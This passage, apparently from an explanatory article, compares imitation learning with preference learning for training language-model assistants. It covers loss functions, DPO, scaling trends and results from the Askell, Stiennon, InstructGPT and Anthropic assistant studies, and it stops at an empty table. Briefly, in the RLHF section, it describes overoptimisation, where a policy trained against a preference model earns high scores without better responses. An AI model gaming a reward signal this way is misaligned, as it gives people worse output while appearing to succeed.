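# How alignment gains from preference learning and from imitation change with model size

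## Imitation, preference learning and what it means to scale better

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Developers first pretrain it on a very large body of writing, much of it from the internet. The pretrained model is good at continuing documents but doesn't reliably answer people. In an example from The RLHF Book, Nathan Lambert's textbook on training models from human feedback, a pretrained model responds to a question about the capital of France with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy. There are two main ways to train such a model further so that it becomes an assistant. In imitation learning, developers train the model to reproduce good responses. In preference learning, they collect judgements about which of two responses is better and train the model on those.

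The two methods may respond differently to model size, which is measured in parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic (2021) reported in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* that models trained on ranked preferences judged responses much better than imitation-trained models did, and that this advantage often grew with size. If the same holds when models write responses as assistants, collecting preference data becomes more worthwhile as models grow.

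### Imitation learning

Imitation learning, which many papers call supervised fine-tuning (SFT), keeps the objective of pretraining and changes the text. Each training example pairs a prompt x with a response y that somebody takes to be good. The model assigns a probability to each token of the response, given the prompt and the tokens before it, and the cross-entropy loss adds up the negative logarithms of these probabilities:

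loss = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + …]

Suppose a response has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. Their product is 0.1, so the loss is −log 0.1, or about 2.30 using the natural logarithm. Training raises the product, and the loss would reach zero only if the model wrote exactly this response every time. Developers usually leave prompt tokens out of the loss so that the model learns to write answers rather than questions. Askell and colleagues found that this masking improved their imitation results significantly.

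Imitation gives every token of a response equal weight, whether it carries the key fact or is filler. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) express this weight as a constant coefficient of 1 in their survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*. The objective also cannot use bad responses to show the model what to avoid. Askell and colleagues point out that a developer whose data vary in quality must either keep only the best examples, which leaves little data, or keep more and train the model to imitate mediocre work.

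### Preference models

A preference model (many papers say "reward model") takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the score r. Developers usually build one from a language model by adding a small output layer that reads the network's internal state at the last token. They then show it pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label for the one that people preferred, and train it with this loss:

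loss = log(1 + exp(r_bad − r_good))

The formula comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. The probability that the better response wins depends only on the difference between the two scores, d = r_good − r_bad, and equals 1 / (1 + exp(−d)). The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. If the better response scores 2 and the worse one scores 1, the predicted chance that the better one wins is 1 / (1 + 0.37), or 73%, and the loss is about 0.31. With equal scores, the chance is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the worse response scores one point higher, the chance drops to 27% and the loss rises to 1.31. When the better response scores 3 points higher, the loss is only 0.05, so pairs that the model already separates widely in the right order have little effect on training.

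A preference model's predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change them. Average raw scores therefore can't be meaningfully compared between small and large preference models. Researchers instead compare accuracy, which is the share of unseen pairs in which the better response gets the higher score.

Researchers can run the same test on an imitation-trained model. Askell and colleagues counted such a model as correct on a pair when it gave the good response a higher average log-probability per token. They used the average because a sum penalises long responses. A study can therefore compare imitation and preference modelling solely as ways of training a model to judge responses, without either model writing one.

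The policy is the model that writes the responses, and the evidence about policies is separate from the evidence about judges. Researchers test a judge on existing pairs, while they test a policy by having people or other models assess what it writes. Askell and colleagues expected judges and policies to improve together, reasoning that a model that struggles to recognise good outcomes will also struggle to produce them. This was a forecast, since their 2021 experiments did not include training a policy against a preference model. Below, preference modelling means training the judge, preference training means fine-tuning the policy from preferences, and preference learning covers both.

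### From preferences to better responses

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually starts from a policy already trained by imitation. Developers train a preference model, use it to score the policy's responses to many prompts, and adjust the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. In Wang and colleagues' version, the policy maximises its average score minus β times a KL divergence, which measures how far its outputs have moved from those of a reference policy, usually the starting model. If β is 0.1 and a response has become 20 times as likely as it was under the reference policy, the penalty on that response is 0.1 × log 20, or about 0.30 points. Developers include the penalty because the preference model only approximates human judgement, and training too hard against it produces responses that score well but are no better, or are worse (overoptimisation). RLHF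 also takes a lot of memory, because the usual algorithm, PPO, keeps four models loaded at once: the policy, the reference, the preference model, and a value model that estimates the score still to come.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues released in 2023, pursues the RLHF objective without a separate preference model. Lambert's *Direct Alignment Algorithms* sets out the derivation. The policy that maximises this objective gives each response a probability proportional to the reference policy's probability times exp(r/β), where r is the response's score. If two responses are equally likely under the reference policy and one scores a point higher, then with β at 0.5 the ideal policy produces it e², or about 7.4, times as often as the other. Solving for r gives β times the log of the ratio between the policy's probability and the reference's, plus a term that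 depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one score is subtracted from another, which leaves the Bradley–Terry loss with the policy's own log-ratios in place of the scores. The policy can therefore train directly on the preference pairs, and it can also be used to score responses. Because the loss depends only on the margin between the two responses, training can lower the probability of the good response as long as the bad one falls further, which imitation never does to its examples. The pairs also tend to come from earlier or other models, which Lambert suspects is one reason reinforcement learning has slightly outperformed DPO in several comparisons.

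Best-of-N sampling does not change the policy. The policy generates N responses, the preference model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. If four responses score 0.4, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, the user sees the second. The extra computation comes at every query, not in training. The method is useful for research because any improvement over a single sample must come from the preference model's choice among the samples. In rejection sampling, a close relative described in Lambert's *Rejection Sampling*, developers also fine-tune the policy on the selected responses with the ordinary imitation loss. Because this method applies an imitation loss to data selected by preference, any comparison of imitation and preference learning has to state which of the two it counts the method as.

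### Scaling laws, level and slope

Researchers discovered that a pretrained model's loss on unseen text falls smoothly as they add parameters or data. An equation that describes the fall is a scaling law. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, explain the best-known one, the Chinchilla law of Hoffmann and colleagues (2022):

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

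Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that remains because part of language is unpredictable to any model. The middle term is the loss added by having too small a model, and the last term is the loss added by having too little data. The β in this equation is unrelated to the β in RLHF. If α were 0.3, every fourfold increase in N would multiply the middle term by 0.66, whatever the starting size, because the term follows a power law. Researchers estimate the constants from many small runs and then forecast the loss of a large run before they start it.

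A fitted law of this kind predicts a specific value for the next model size, so one more training run can prove it wrong. A trend across a few sizes shows only that performance rose, or that a gap widened, between the models trained. Data on preference models can fall between the two. When Askell and colleagues plotted loss against size on their fine-tuning tests, some curves followed a fairly clean power law, but many deviated from one. On large public preference datasets, their biggest model, with 52 billion parameters, deviated from the trend. They did not know why, but suggested too little data, a limit set by randomness in the data, or poorly chosen training settings.

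A scaling law that fits well can still fail when its assumptions don't hold. The Chinchilla law assumes that the model sees each training token once. Lovelace and colleagues trained hundreds of models with up to 16 passes over the same text and found that the law's forecasts were too optimistic, especially with more passes and with models that were large for their data. In one test with 250 million unique tokens, the model chosen using the law reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) of 25.3. With the same amount of compute, a model 2.5 times as large that made fewer than half as many passes reached 22.9. Fine-tuning datasets are small, and Askell and colleagues made four passes over some of theirs, so extrapolations from small assistants to large ones could fail in the same way.

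Two quantities describe how a method fares as models grow. Its *level* is how well it does at a given size. Its *slope* is how much it gains as size increases, for instance with each tenfold increase in parameters. Preference learning could have a higher level than imitation and the same slope, in which case its advantage would stay constant. To say that it "scales better" is to make a claim about slope, and slopes depend on the unit of measurement. The numbers below are invented:

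| Model | Imitation | Preference learning | Gap in percentage points | Gap in log-odds | Ratio of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60% | 70% | 10 | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Large | 90% | 95% | 5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Measured in percentage points, imitation is catching up with preference learning, as the gap between them halves from the small model size to the large one. Measured in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, the gap grows by about two thirds. The ratio of errors also shows preference learning's advantage growing, since it makes three quarters as many mistakes as imitation at the small size and half as many at the large one.

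None of these units is the correct one. Percentage points suit readers who want to know how many more queries will turn out well, and the ratio of errors suits those who worry about the remaining failures. Log-odds are the natural unit of the Bradley–Terry model. They also underlie the Elo ratings that researchers borrow from chess, in which a lead of 100 points means a 64% win rate, or 0.58 in log-odds. If both methods are above 50% and improving, and preference learning's lead widens in percentage points, it also widens in the other two units. A lead that narrows in percentage points may grow or shrink in the others, so a report that preference learning gains less at larger sizes should be checked in all three units.

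### What counts as alignment

Performance here usually means some measure of "alignment". Askell and colleagues call an AI system aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless. A helpful assistant makes a clear attempt at the task and asks for details it needs. An honest one gives accurate information, expresses the right amount of confidence (its claims at 80% confidence should be right 80% of the time) and does not misrepresent its own abilities. A harmless one avoids offensive or discriminatory language and declines to help with dangerous acts. These criteria can conflict. An honest remark may hurt the person who asked for it, and helping one person build a bomb may harm others. Alignment training may also reduce the model's ability on unrelated tasks, which researchers call an alignment tax.

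Researchers measure these qualities by asking people which response they prefer, by accuracy on tests with known answers, and by ratings of harm from people or automatic detectors. These measures can show opposite trends. Askell and colleagues wrote about 200 comparisons to test for the three qualities, and larger models did somewhat better on them even without alignment training or prompting. But the text these models produced also became steadily more toxic with size, according to an automatic detector. The models did best on the honesty comparisons, yet they still made things up when people talked to them. Askell and colleagues concede that their honesty questions partly measured how much a model knows.

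Human preference is also an imperfect measure of how gains change with model size. In the same study, contractors compared assistants of five sizes, all given the same prompt. Up to 13 billion parameters, they preferred each model to the next smaller one in 60 to 66% of comparisons, but they preferred the 52-billion-parameter model to the 13-billion one in only 55%. Askell and colleagues did not believe the two models were equally capable, and attributed the result to the contractors' limited training and their incentive to finish quickly. If that is right, a slope based on human preference can flatten simply because raters can no longer tell the models apart.

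## The 2021 Anthropic comparison across seven model sizes

Askell and colleagues studied when preference models evaluate responses better than imitation-trained models do, and by how much. They pretrained seven language models with 13 million, 42 million, 197 million, 810 million, 2.7 billion, 13 billion and 52 billion parameters. All seven had the same ratio of width to depth and were trained on 400 billion tokens, about 90% of them ordinary text and 10% Python code. Differences between the models should therefore come from their size and the extra computation it requires, not from their training data. The team then fine-tuned models on nine datasets, by imitation and as preference models, and compared how accurately the two kinds of model evaluated unseen examples.

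### Training and scoring the judges

Each training example was a pair of texts, one better than the other. The preference model trained on both texts with the Bradley–Terry loss, while the imitation model trained only on the better one. The imitation model then ranked new pairs by average log-probability per token. Suppose the better of two summaries has 12 tokens whose log-probabilities add up to −24, and the worse has 6 tokens that add up to −15. The averages are −2.0 and −2.5, so the imitation model ranks the pair correctly. Ranking by totals would put the worse summary first because the better one is longer.

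The team used the pairwise loss even for datasets whose examples are either right or wrong. If a text was labeled "good" or "bad", they made a pair from one copy with the right label and one with the wrong label. They acknowledge that it would be more natural to train a model to predict whether each example is correct. But because all the preference models trained on the same objective, a change of loss function can't explain why preference modeling beat imitation on some datasets and not on others.

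### The nine datasets

Askell and colleagues classed three of the datasets as ranked, meaning that the examples fall on a quality scale with many levels. They classed the other six as binary because the examples have only two possible labels.

| Dataset | Type | Task | What counts as correct | Preference model compared with imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learn to Summarize | Ranked | Choose the better of two summaries of a Reddit post | Agreeing with the human ranking | Far better |
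| HellaSwag | Ranked | Choose the most sensible continuation of an event | Picking the right ending from all the options | Far better |
| Utilitarianism | Ranked | Choose the scenario that is more pleasant for the character | Picking the right scenario | Better |
| Code Correctness | Binary | Pick out Python code that works | Top-ranked sample passes its tests | Similar |
| Lambada | Binary | Supply the last word of a passage | Top-ranked answer is right | Similar |
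| Commonsense Morality | Binary | Decide whether an action is morally acceptable | Right label | Similar |
| Deontology | Binary | Decide whether a statement is reasonable, given duties and rules | Every label in a group is right | Similar |
| Justice | Binary | Decide whether a statement is reasonable, given impartiality and desert | Every label in a group is right | Similar |
| Virtue | Binary | Decide whether a character shows a given trait | Every label in a group is right | Similar |

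The summaries came from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), for which OpenAI paid trained workers to compare short summaries of Reddit posts. The Anthropic team reshuffled these comparisons into 64,000 training pairs and 29,000 test pairs. They regard this as a defining example of ranked data, because a post has no single correct summary, but one of any two is usually better. For HellaSwag, a test of common sense, they made training pairs from the right ending and a randomly chosen wrong one. Utilitarianism and the last four datasets in the table belong to a collection called Ethics.

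The team built Code Correctness themselves. They gathered about 500,000 Python functions from public repositories, each with tests that ran at least half of its lines. They kept each function's definition and description, discarded the code, and had each of their models up to 13 billion parameters write eight replacements. They then ran the tests to see which replacements worked. Each training pair contained one working version and one broken version of the same function. Since models had written both, a preference model could not succeed merely by telling human code from machine code.

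The test for code was also more demanding than choosing between two texts. A model wrote 100 versions of each new function, a judge of the same size ranked them, and the team calculated how often the top-ranked version would work if the judge had only k versions to choose from:

acc@k = sum over i of correctᵢ × C(N − i, k − 1) / C(N, k)

N is the number of versions, i is a version's rank, and correctᵢ is 1 if that version passes and 0 if it fails. C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the probability that version i is in a random group of k and ranks highest in it. Suppose k is 2 and there are four versions, of which only those ranked first and third pass. Their fractions are 3/6 and 1/6, so acc@2 is 67%, compared with 50% for a judge that chooses at random.

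For Lambada, the team sampled answers from their own models and trained the preference models to tell right answers from wrong ones. The preference models and the imitation-trained models then each ranked 100 sampled answers to every test passage.

### Results on ranked and binary data

The team plotted the accuracies and described the gaps in words. On Learn to Summarize and HellaSwag, preference models did "far better" than imitation-trained ones, and on Utilitarianism they did "significantly better". On all six binary datasets, the two methods had similar accuracy. The team also took the difference in accuracy on each dataset, averaged it within each type and plotted it against model size. The average for ranked data was large and grew with size, while the average for binary data stayed close to zero. (This chart leaves out the 52-billion-parameter model's code result, because generating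 enough samples would have taken too much computation.)

Askell and colleagues are more confident that ranked preference modelling outperforms imitation than that it improves faster with model size. They write that it "greatly improves" on imitation. They describe preference models as scaling "significantly better" on ranked data in a caption and "somewhat better" in the main text, while in the abstract they write only that these models "often" scale more favourably. HellaSwag is the only dataset whose scaling they single out. They describe the pattern as fairly clean and consistent, but suggest that further work could improve understanding of it.

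They also didn't fit an exponent to the gap, so the result is a trend across seven sizes, not a scaling law. A single exponent might not have fitted well, because on some datasets the preference models' loss began to fall faster at around a hundred million parameters.

The choice of unit makes little difference to the ranked result, provided both methods were above chance and improving. A binary gap near zero is less informative, because a small difference in accuracy can correspond to a substantial relative difference in errors. If imitation scored 97% and preference modelling 98%, preference modelling would make a third fewer errors. In log-odds, its lead would be 0.42, about the same as a lead of 70% over 60%.

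The scoring of Deontology, Justice and Virtue partly addresses this worry. On these datasets, a model gets credit only if it labels every example in a group correctly, which magnifies small differences. If groups have four examples and errors are independent, a model that labels 90% of examples correctly would get 66% of groups right, and one that labels 92% correctly would get 72%. The two methods still scored about the same, at least on the easier of each Ethics dataset's two test sets, which is the one the team charted.

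### Why ranked data might favour preference models

The team found the direction of the result intuitive but its size "rather stark". They explain the result by imitation's difficulty with data of mixed quality. For example, three summaries of a post, A, B and C, in descending order of quality, form three pairs: A beats B, A beats C and B beats C. An imitation model trained on the winners trains on A twice and B once, so it also learns to write B, even though B lost to A. A preference model trained on the same pairs can learn the whole order. This problem disappears when every example is either right or wrong, because each winner is then fully correct.

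The mathematics suggests another reason for the draw on the four binary Ethics datasets. Here the response is only a label, and imitation means raising the probability of the right one. Once the model has learned that one of two labels always follows the text, their probabilities add up to 1, so raising one lowers the other. Call the network's raw outputs for the two labels s_right and s_wrong. The imitation loss is then:

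−log p_right = −log [exp(s_right) / (exp(s_right) + exp(s_wrong))] = log(1 + exp(s_wrong − s_right))

This is the preference loss with raw outputs in place of scores. A model that gives the right label a probability of 80% has a loss of 0.22 under either formula. On such data, the two methods have almost the same objective, so neither is likely to do much better than the other.

Longer texts differ from short labels because training that makes one summary more probable takes probability from an enormous number of other possible texts, and perhaps very little from the particular summary that was judged worse. The difference in these results might therefore depend on whether the texts are short labels or longer, rather than on whether there are two levels of quality or many.

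Code Correctness is the only dataset that can separate these explanations, because its responses are long but its labels are binary. The two methods tied on it, which favours Askell and colleagues' account. But the imitation model had an unusual advantage on this task. The team had trained their code models on another 100 billion tokens of Python before the comparison, so the imitation model had already seen a great deal of similar code. Askell and colleagues suggest that this strong baseline explains why their result differs from that of Cobbe and colleagues (2021), who worked on maths problems with thousands of times less data. They make a similar point about Lambada, where the task is to predict the next word, which is what pretraining teaches. Imitation may therefore have done well on two of the six binary datasets because of pretraining, and on the other four the two losses are nearly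 the same.

### The case for larger preference models

Askell and colleagues studied these trends mainly to find out what to expect from reinforcement learning. In RLHF, a policy learns about quality only through the preference model's scores, so if two responses get the same score, nothing pushes the policy towards the better one. If a larger preference model gives different scores to responses that a smaller one scores the same, the policy can learn a distinction that it could not have learned from the smaller model. Much of what people want from an assistant is also a matter of degree, such as how clear an explanation is or how tactful a refusal is, and this resembles the ranked data on which preference models did best.

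Imitation has no equivalent way to improve, because a larger model can copy its examples more faithfully but the examples do not get better. Askell and colleagues worry that a prompted model will only blend the behaviour it has been shown and never exceed it. The same concern applies to fine-tuning on demonstrations. They therefore expected the results of reinforcement learning to improve "roughly in proportion with preference modeling capabilities", and considered the ranked results encouraging for alignment work based on human preferences. Better preference models would also help in other ways, such as filtering a model's output or supporting proposals to train advanced systems by having models evaluate one another.

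The preference models' calibration, or how well their predicted probabilities match actual results, gives this argument some further support. Among models given an extra stage of training on public comparison data, all but the smallest were very well calibrated on held-out summaries. Calibration matters for RLHF because the policy learns from the size of the scores as well as their order.

But because of the risk of overoptimisation, a judge used in reinforcement learning has to do more than rank a given pair correctly. The tests on code and Lambada come closest to measuring this, because the judge had to find the best of many samples. A good judge should do better with more samples, since at least one of them is more likely to be right. Yet performance on code sometimes fell as the number of samples grew, so the judge must have been giving its highest scores to broken programs, which the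 team calls a failure of robustness. Code and Lambada are both binary datasets, where preference models had no advantage to begin with. On the ranked datasets, where the advantage was large, the judges only had to choose among a few fixed options.

### How firm the ranked and binary types are

The pattern across the nine datasets is unlikely to have arisen by chance. There are 84 ways to choose three datasets from nine, so if the ranked label had nothing to do with the gap, the three ranked datasets would be the three with large gaps only one time in 84. This calculation assumes that the labels are objective and the datasets are independent, and neither assumption is secure. Five of the nine datasets come from the same collection, and four of those five are binary and have a similar format.

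Classifying a dataset as binary or ranked is partly a matter of judgement, as Askell and colleagues admit. They point out that code either passes its tests or fails, while its quality seems to be a continuum. HellaSwag is the hardest dataset to classify. Each question has exactly one right answer, which would usually make it binary, but the team calls it ranked because the right ending is only the most sensible option, not uniquely correct. By that standard, Commonsense Morality could arguably be ranked too, since some actions are more acceptable than others. If datasets were instead classified by the form of their labels, HellaSwag would be binary. The binary group would then contain one of the largest gaps in the study, and only two ranked datasets would remain.

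This objection doesn't apply to Learn to Summarize, because workers compared the summaries directly and quality comes in degrees. It is also the dataset closest to an assistant's work, because it uses human judgements of text that a model might write. The evidence that preference models evaluate this kind of text better is therefore stronger than the evidence for the general rule about ranked and binary data.

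### Could the preference models be detecting machine-written text?

The ability to recognise machine-written text could also explain the HellaSwag result. Askell and colleagues mention in a later experiment that a language model wrote all of the dataset's wrong endings. A preference model that had learned only to recognise such text could in principle answer every question correctly without any common sense. The imitation model might have the opposite bias. Language models tend to write words that language models consider probable, so a machine-written ending may get a high log-probability whether or not it makes sense. Larger models could also be better at spotting machine-written text, which would account for some of the growth in the gap.

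All of this is an inference, but the later experiment offers some support. The team first trained preference models on pairs of Reddit comments, then fine-tuned them on other datasets. In one version people had written both comments in each pair, and in another a model had written the worse one. Training on the mixed pairs improved results significantly on HellaSwag and somewhat on Learn to Summarize. The effect was inconsistent on the Ethics datasets, which contain no model-written text. The team suspected that the mixed pairs helped because the test data also contained model-written text.

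Detecting machine-written text can't explain all of the preference models' advantage, however. They also beat imitation on Utilitarianism, which contains no machine text. On the summaries, detection could help only when a pair included one human summary and one written by a model. Adding up the figures that Stiennon and colleagues list for their final preference models' training data shows that about 44% of the comparisons were of this kind. The other 56% were between two model-written summaries, where detection wouldn't help.

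Askell and colleagues also trained models to classify each token in a passage as human or machine text. They took passages from the pretraining data and left a third unchanged. A 13-billion-parameter model took over partway through another third and wrote everything after the opening in the rest. The team then used these detectors to rank sampled answers on a few language benchmarks, ranking answers higher if they looked more human. The detectors did worse than the original language model, and their rankings were less robust.

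The mathematics of the task explains why. Suppose that people write a certain token with probability P and the model writes it with probability Q. If human and machine text are equally common, the best possible detector gives the token this chance of being human:

D = P / (P + Q)

A token that people write 30% of the time and the model writes 10% of the time has a D of 0.75. A token that people write 2% of the time and the model writes 0.2% of the time has a D of 0.91. The detector ranks the second token higher, even though people write the first one 15 times as often. Its output depends on how far the model underestimates a token, and is a poor guide to whether the token is a good answer. Multiplying D / (1 − D) by Q recovers P, and when the team combined their detectors with the language model this way, the combination ranked Lambada answers better than the language model alone.

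So recognising machine-written text is not enough to make a model a good judge. It is still a plausible shortcut on HellaSwag, where every wrong option is machine-written and the preference model is trained to compare those options with the correct, human-written ones.

### Log-probability as a judge of quality

A more basic objection is that the study tested imitation models as judges, although developers train them to write responses. Preference models are trained to score responses, whereas an imitation model's log-probability measures how expected a text is. An ordinary but wrong answer may well be more probable than an unusual and excellent one. Stiennon and colleagues observe that the imitation objective does not distinguish important errors, such as making up facts, from unimportant ones, such as choosing a different synonym.

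They had already tested log-probability as a judge of summaries, using models with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters and measuring how often each model's choice between two summaries matched a labeler's. In the table below, each cell lists the smaller judge's figure first and the larger judge's second, and the gaps are the differences between the two columns.

| Who wrote the summaries | Log-probability | Preference model | Gap in percentage points |
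|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B imitation policy, Reddit posts | 58.7%, 61.9% | 65.8%, 70.8% | 7.1, 8.9 |
| 6.7B imitation policy, Reddit posts | 54.5%, 54.3% | 67.5%, 69.7% | 13.0, 15.4 |
| 6.7B RLHF policy, Reddit posts | 48.0%, 47.3% | 57.4%, 62.3% | 9.4, 15.0 |
| 6.7B imitation policy, news articles | 45.7%, 47.6% | 64.8%, 66.5% | 19.1, 18.9 |

The preference models are more accurate in every row, by 7 to 19 points, including on news articles they had never trained on. This agrees with the Anthropic finding about the level of performance. Log-probability does worst on the RLHF policy's summaries and on news, where it is no better than chance. Stiennon and colleagues concluded that larger imitation-trained models did not reliably agree with labelers more often than smaller ones.

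The table is weaker evidence about how the gap changes with model size. The gap grows in three rows and stays almost the same in the fourth, but each percentage has a standard error of between one and slightly over two points. If the errors were independent, the largest increase, from 9.4 to 15.0 points, would be about 1.3 standard errors. The real uncertainty is probably smaller, because all the judges saw summaries from the same pool. The effect of size on the preference models' own accuracy is better documented. Stiennon and colleagues trained seven of them, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, and found that accuracy rose by about 1.8% with each doubling in size. That growth can't continue indefinitely, because labelers agreed with one another only 60 to 71% of the time on the summaries in the table.

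The same tests suggest why a larger imitation model's log-probabilities were barely better at predicting labelers' choices. On Reddit summaries, the small and large imitation models assigned higher probability to the same summary in 90 to 93% of pairs, while the two preference models agreed in only 71 to 79%. Because the imitation model's choices changed so little with size, its agreement with labelers could not rise much.

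These results don't carry over exactly to the Anthropic study. Stiennon and colleagues trained their imitation models on summaries Reddit users wrote of their own posts, whereas the Anthropic models imitated the winners of comparisons. Length probably also affected the two studies differently. In the OpenAI tests, log-probability picked the shorter Reddit summary 70 to 74% of the time, as one would expect from summing log-probabilities without dividing by length. Labelers slightly favoured longer summaries of Reddit posts, and on news articles they chose the longer one in 62% of pairs. The Anthropic team averaged log-probabilities, which should have removed much of this handicap.

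Even the average may undersell what an imitation model has learned. For their own set of about 200 comparisons on helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, Askell and colleagues used a different measure. They subtracted the log-probability of the response on its own from its log-probability after the question:

score = log P(response | question) − log P(response)

The subtraction removes the advantage of stock phrases that are probable in any context. Suppose "I'm not sure" has a log-probability of −4 after a particular question and −5 without it, while a specific answer has −9 and −20. The plain log-probability favours "I'm not sure", but the adjusted scores are 1 and 11, which favour the specific answer. The team reports that this measure made a significant difference on their 200 comparisons, but they used the plain average when comparing imitation with preference models. Some of the gap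 on ranked data could therefore reflect how they scored answers with the imitation model, although only a very large correction would bring log-probability level with the preference models in the OpenAI results.

The objection doesn't affect the finding about judges, since a developer who needs a judge should train one for the purpose. But it limits what the gap can show about assistants. A policy writes well if most of its probability falls on good responses, and it can do so while still giving the worse of two particular responses a higher probability. An imitation model could therefore write steadily better responses as it grows, even if its log-probabilities remain a poor guide to quality.

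## Trained assistants compared at several sizes

Askell and colleagues compared only models that judge responses, so evidence about assistants has to come from other studies. An ideal study would train assistants both by imitation and on preferences, starting from the same pretrained models at three or more sizes. With only two sizes, one unusually good or bad model could account for the trend with size.

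Four studies come closest to this design. Stiennon and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a set of models that follow written instructions. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a conversational assistant trained at Anthropic. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic paid people to provoke such assistants into harmful replies. In the table, B stands for billion parameters.

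| Study | Sizes trained by imitation | Sizes trained on preferences | What the imitation models copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | 1.3B, 3B, 6.7B, 13B | 1.3B, 6.7B | Reddit users' summaries of their own posts |
| Ouyang and colleagues | 1.3B, 6B, 175B | 1.3B, 6B, 175B | Answers by paid labelers |
| Bai and colleagues | None | Several, up to 52B | – |
| Ganguli and colleagues | None | 2.7B, 13B, 52B | – |

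Only the InstructGPT study has both a preference-trained and an imitation-trained policy at every size. The baseline in the two Anthropic studies is a model prompted with example conversations in which an assistant is helpful, honest and harmless. In some cases, the baseline is instead a model trained by context distillation to respond without the prompt as it did with it. Distillation is a kind of imitation, but the model copies only its own prompted behaviour, and Bai and colleagues describe the step as "much more like simple prompting". We therefore can't tell from the Anthropic studies how preference training compares with imitation of good examples. All four studies used reinforcement learning and predate DPO, so their slopes may not hold for assistants trained with DPO.

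### How far ahead the preference-trained policies were

Stiennon and colleagues asked labelers to compare each model's summary of a post with the one the post's author had written. Labelers preferred the summary from a 1.3B-parameter model trained on preferences in 61% of comparisons, and the summary from an imitation-trained model ten times its size in 43%.

Part of the preference-trained policies' advantage came from writing longer summaries, which labelers tended to prefer within the 48-token limit. To separate length from quality, the team fitted a statistical model that predicted each choice from the identity of the two policies and the ratio of the summaries' lengths, then used it to estimate win rates for summaries of equal length. After this adjustment, the preference-trained policies' win rates fell by about five percentage points, and the 6.7B policy won about 65% of comparisons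 with the human summaries. At that size, length explained about a third of the gap between the two methods.

Labelers also rated summaries from the 6.7B models on a seven-point scale, and the preference-trained policy scored higher on accuracy, coherence and coverage of the post. It received the top overall score 45% of the time, compared with 20% for the imitation policy and 23% for the human summaries.

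The imitation policies were at a disadvantage, however, because they learned from whatever Reddit users had written. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that a fair test would have required spending as much labeler time on writing good summaries as on comparing them, which they could not afford.

Ouyang and colleagues came closer to a fair test. Their labelers wrote demonstrations for training, and the imitation models trained on about 13,000 prompts with these answers. The preference model trained on rankings of responses to about 33,000 prompts, so the two methods still had unequal amounts of data. But the imitation models got some help from preference data, because the team chose the final version of each by its score from the preference model. They had found that this score predicted human ratings better than the loss on unseen demonstrations did. That loss began to rise after one pass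 through the data, but human ratings kept improving with further passes, and the final models were trained for 16 passes.

Even against this stronger baseline, InstructGPT won 73.4% (± 2 points) of comparisons with the 175B imitation model. That is a lead of 1.01 in log-odds, or about 176 Elo points. The labelers judged responses to prompts from customers whose data the team had not used in training. A second group of labelers, who had produced no training data, ranked the models similarly.

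In a better-known result from the same study, labelers preferred the 1.3B InstructGPT to the 175B GPT-3. This result is less relevant here because that GPT-3 had received no fine-tuning. The comparison shows the value of training a model to follow instructions, but not how much of that value training on demonstrations alone would have provided.

In log-odds, the 1.3B and 13B summarisers scored 0.45 and −0.28 against the human summaries, a gap of 0.73. If the Bradley–Terry model held exactly, the smaller policy would win about 67% of direct comparisons with the larger one. The InstructGPT results can test this kind of inference through a common opponent, because Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned 175B models on FLAN and T0, two large collections of academic language tasks. Against the imitation model, the FLAN model won 29.8% of comparisons and InstructGPT won 73.4%. These rates imply that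 InstructGPT would beat the FLAN model 87% of the time, but in direct comparisons it won 78%. For T0 the prediction is 88% and the result was 79%. The 67% figure for the summarisers may be too high in the same way, but the smaller policy's lead is large enough that it would almost certainly still win more often.

### Whether imitation has a ceiling

The human summaries help test the concern that imitation cannot exceed its examples. A policy that imitated Reddit users perfectly would write summaries as good as theirs on average and win half the time. The 13B imitation policy won 43% of the time, seven points short of that level. The preference-trained policies exceeded 50% and improved with size, from 61% at 1.3B to about 70% at 6.7B before the correction for length.

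Bai and colleagues found a similar result with better examples. They hired professional writers to compose conversations in which an assistant gave helpful and honest replies, the kind of text a developer would collect for imitation. Crowdworkers preferred the replies of the team's best preference-trained assistant to the writers' replies about 57% of the time. A perfect imitator of the writers would have tied with them. Bai and colleagues caution that the result may not represent real tasks, and that nobody was trying to make the assistant fail.

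If imitation levels off at the quality of its examples and preference training does not, preference training must eventually improve faster as models grow. But the limit on imitation is not strict, because a model that has learned what people usually write could do better than a typical person. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, generated summaries by always choosing the most probable next token, which can filter out the occasional mistakes of individual writers.

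In their tests on news articles, labelers gave the reference summaries an average of 5.54 out of 7, but gave 5.92 to summaries from T5, a Google model that other researchers had fine-tuned to imitate those references. However, the references were poor examples. News sites had written them as highlights for readers who had already seen the headline, so some omitted a key point or added facts that weren't in the article. Copying an article's first three sentences scored higher than either, at 6.23. An imitator can probably surpass flawed examples more easily than careful ones, so developers who pay for excellent demonstrations can expect less improvement over them.

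### Quality ratings for news summaries

The news articles also give the clearest measurement of slope in the summarisation study. None of the policies below had trained on news summaries. Stiennon and colleagues prompted the pretrained models with examples of good summaries and trained the other policies to summarise Reddit posts. The figures are average quality on the seven-point scale, and the last two rows are differences between those averages.

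| Policy | 1.3B | 6.7B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
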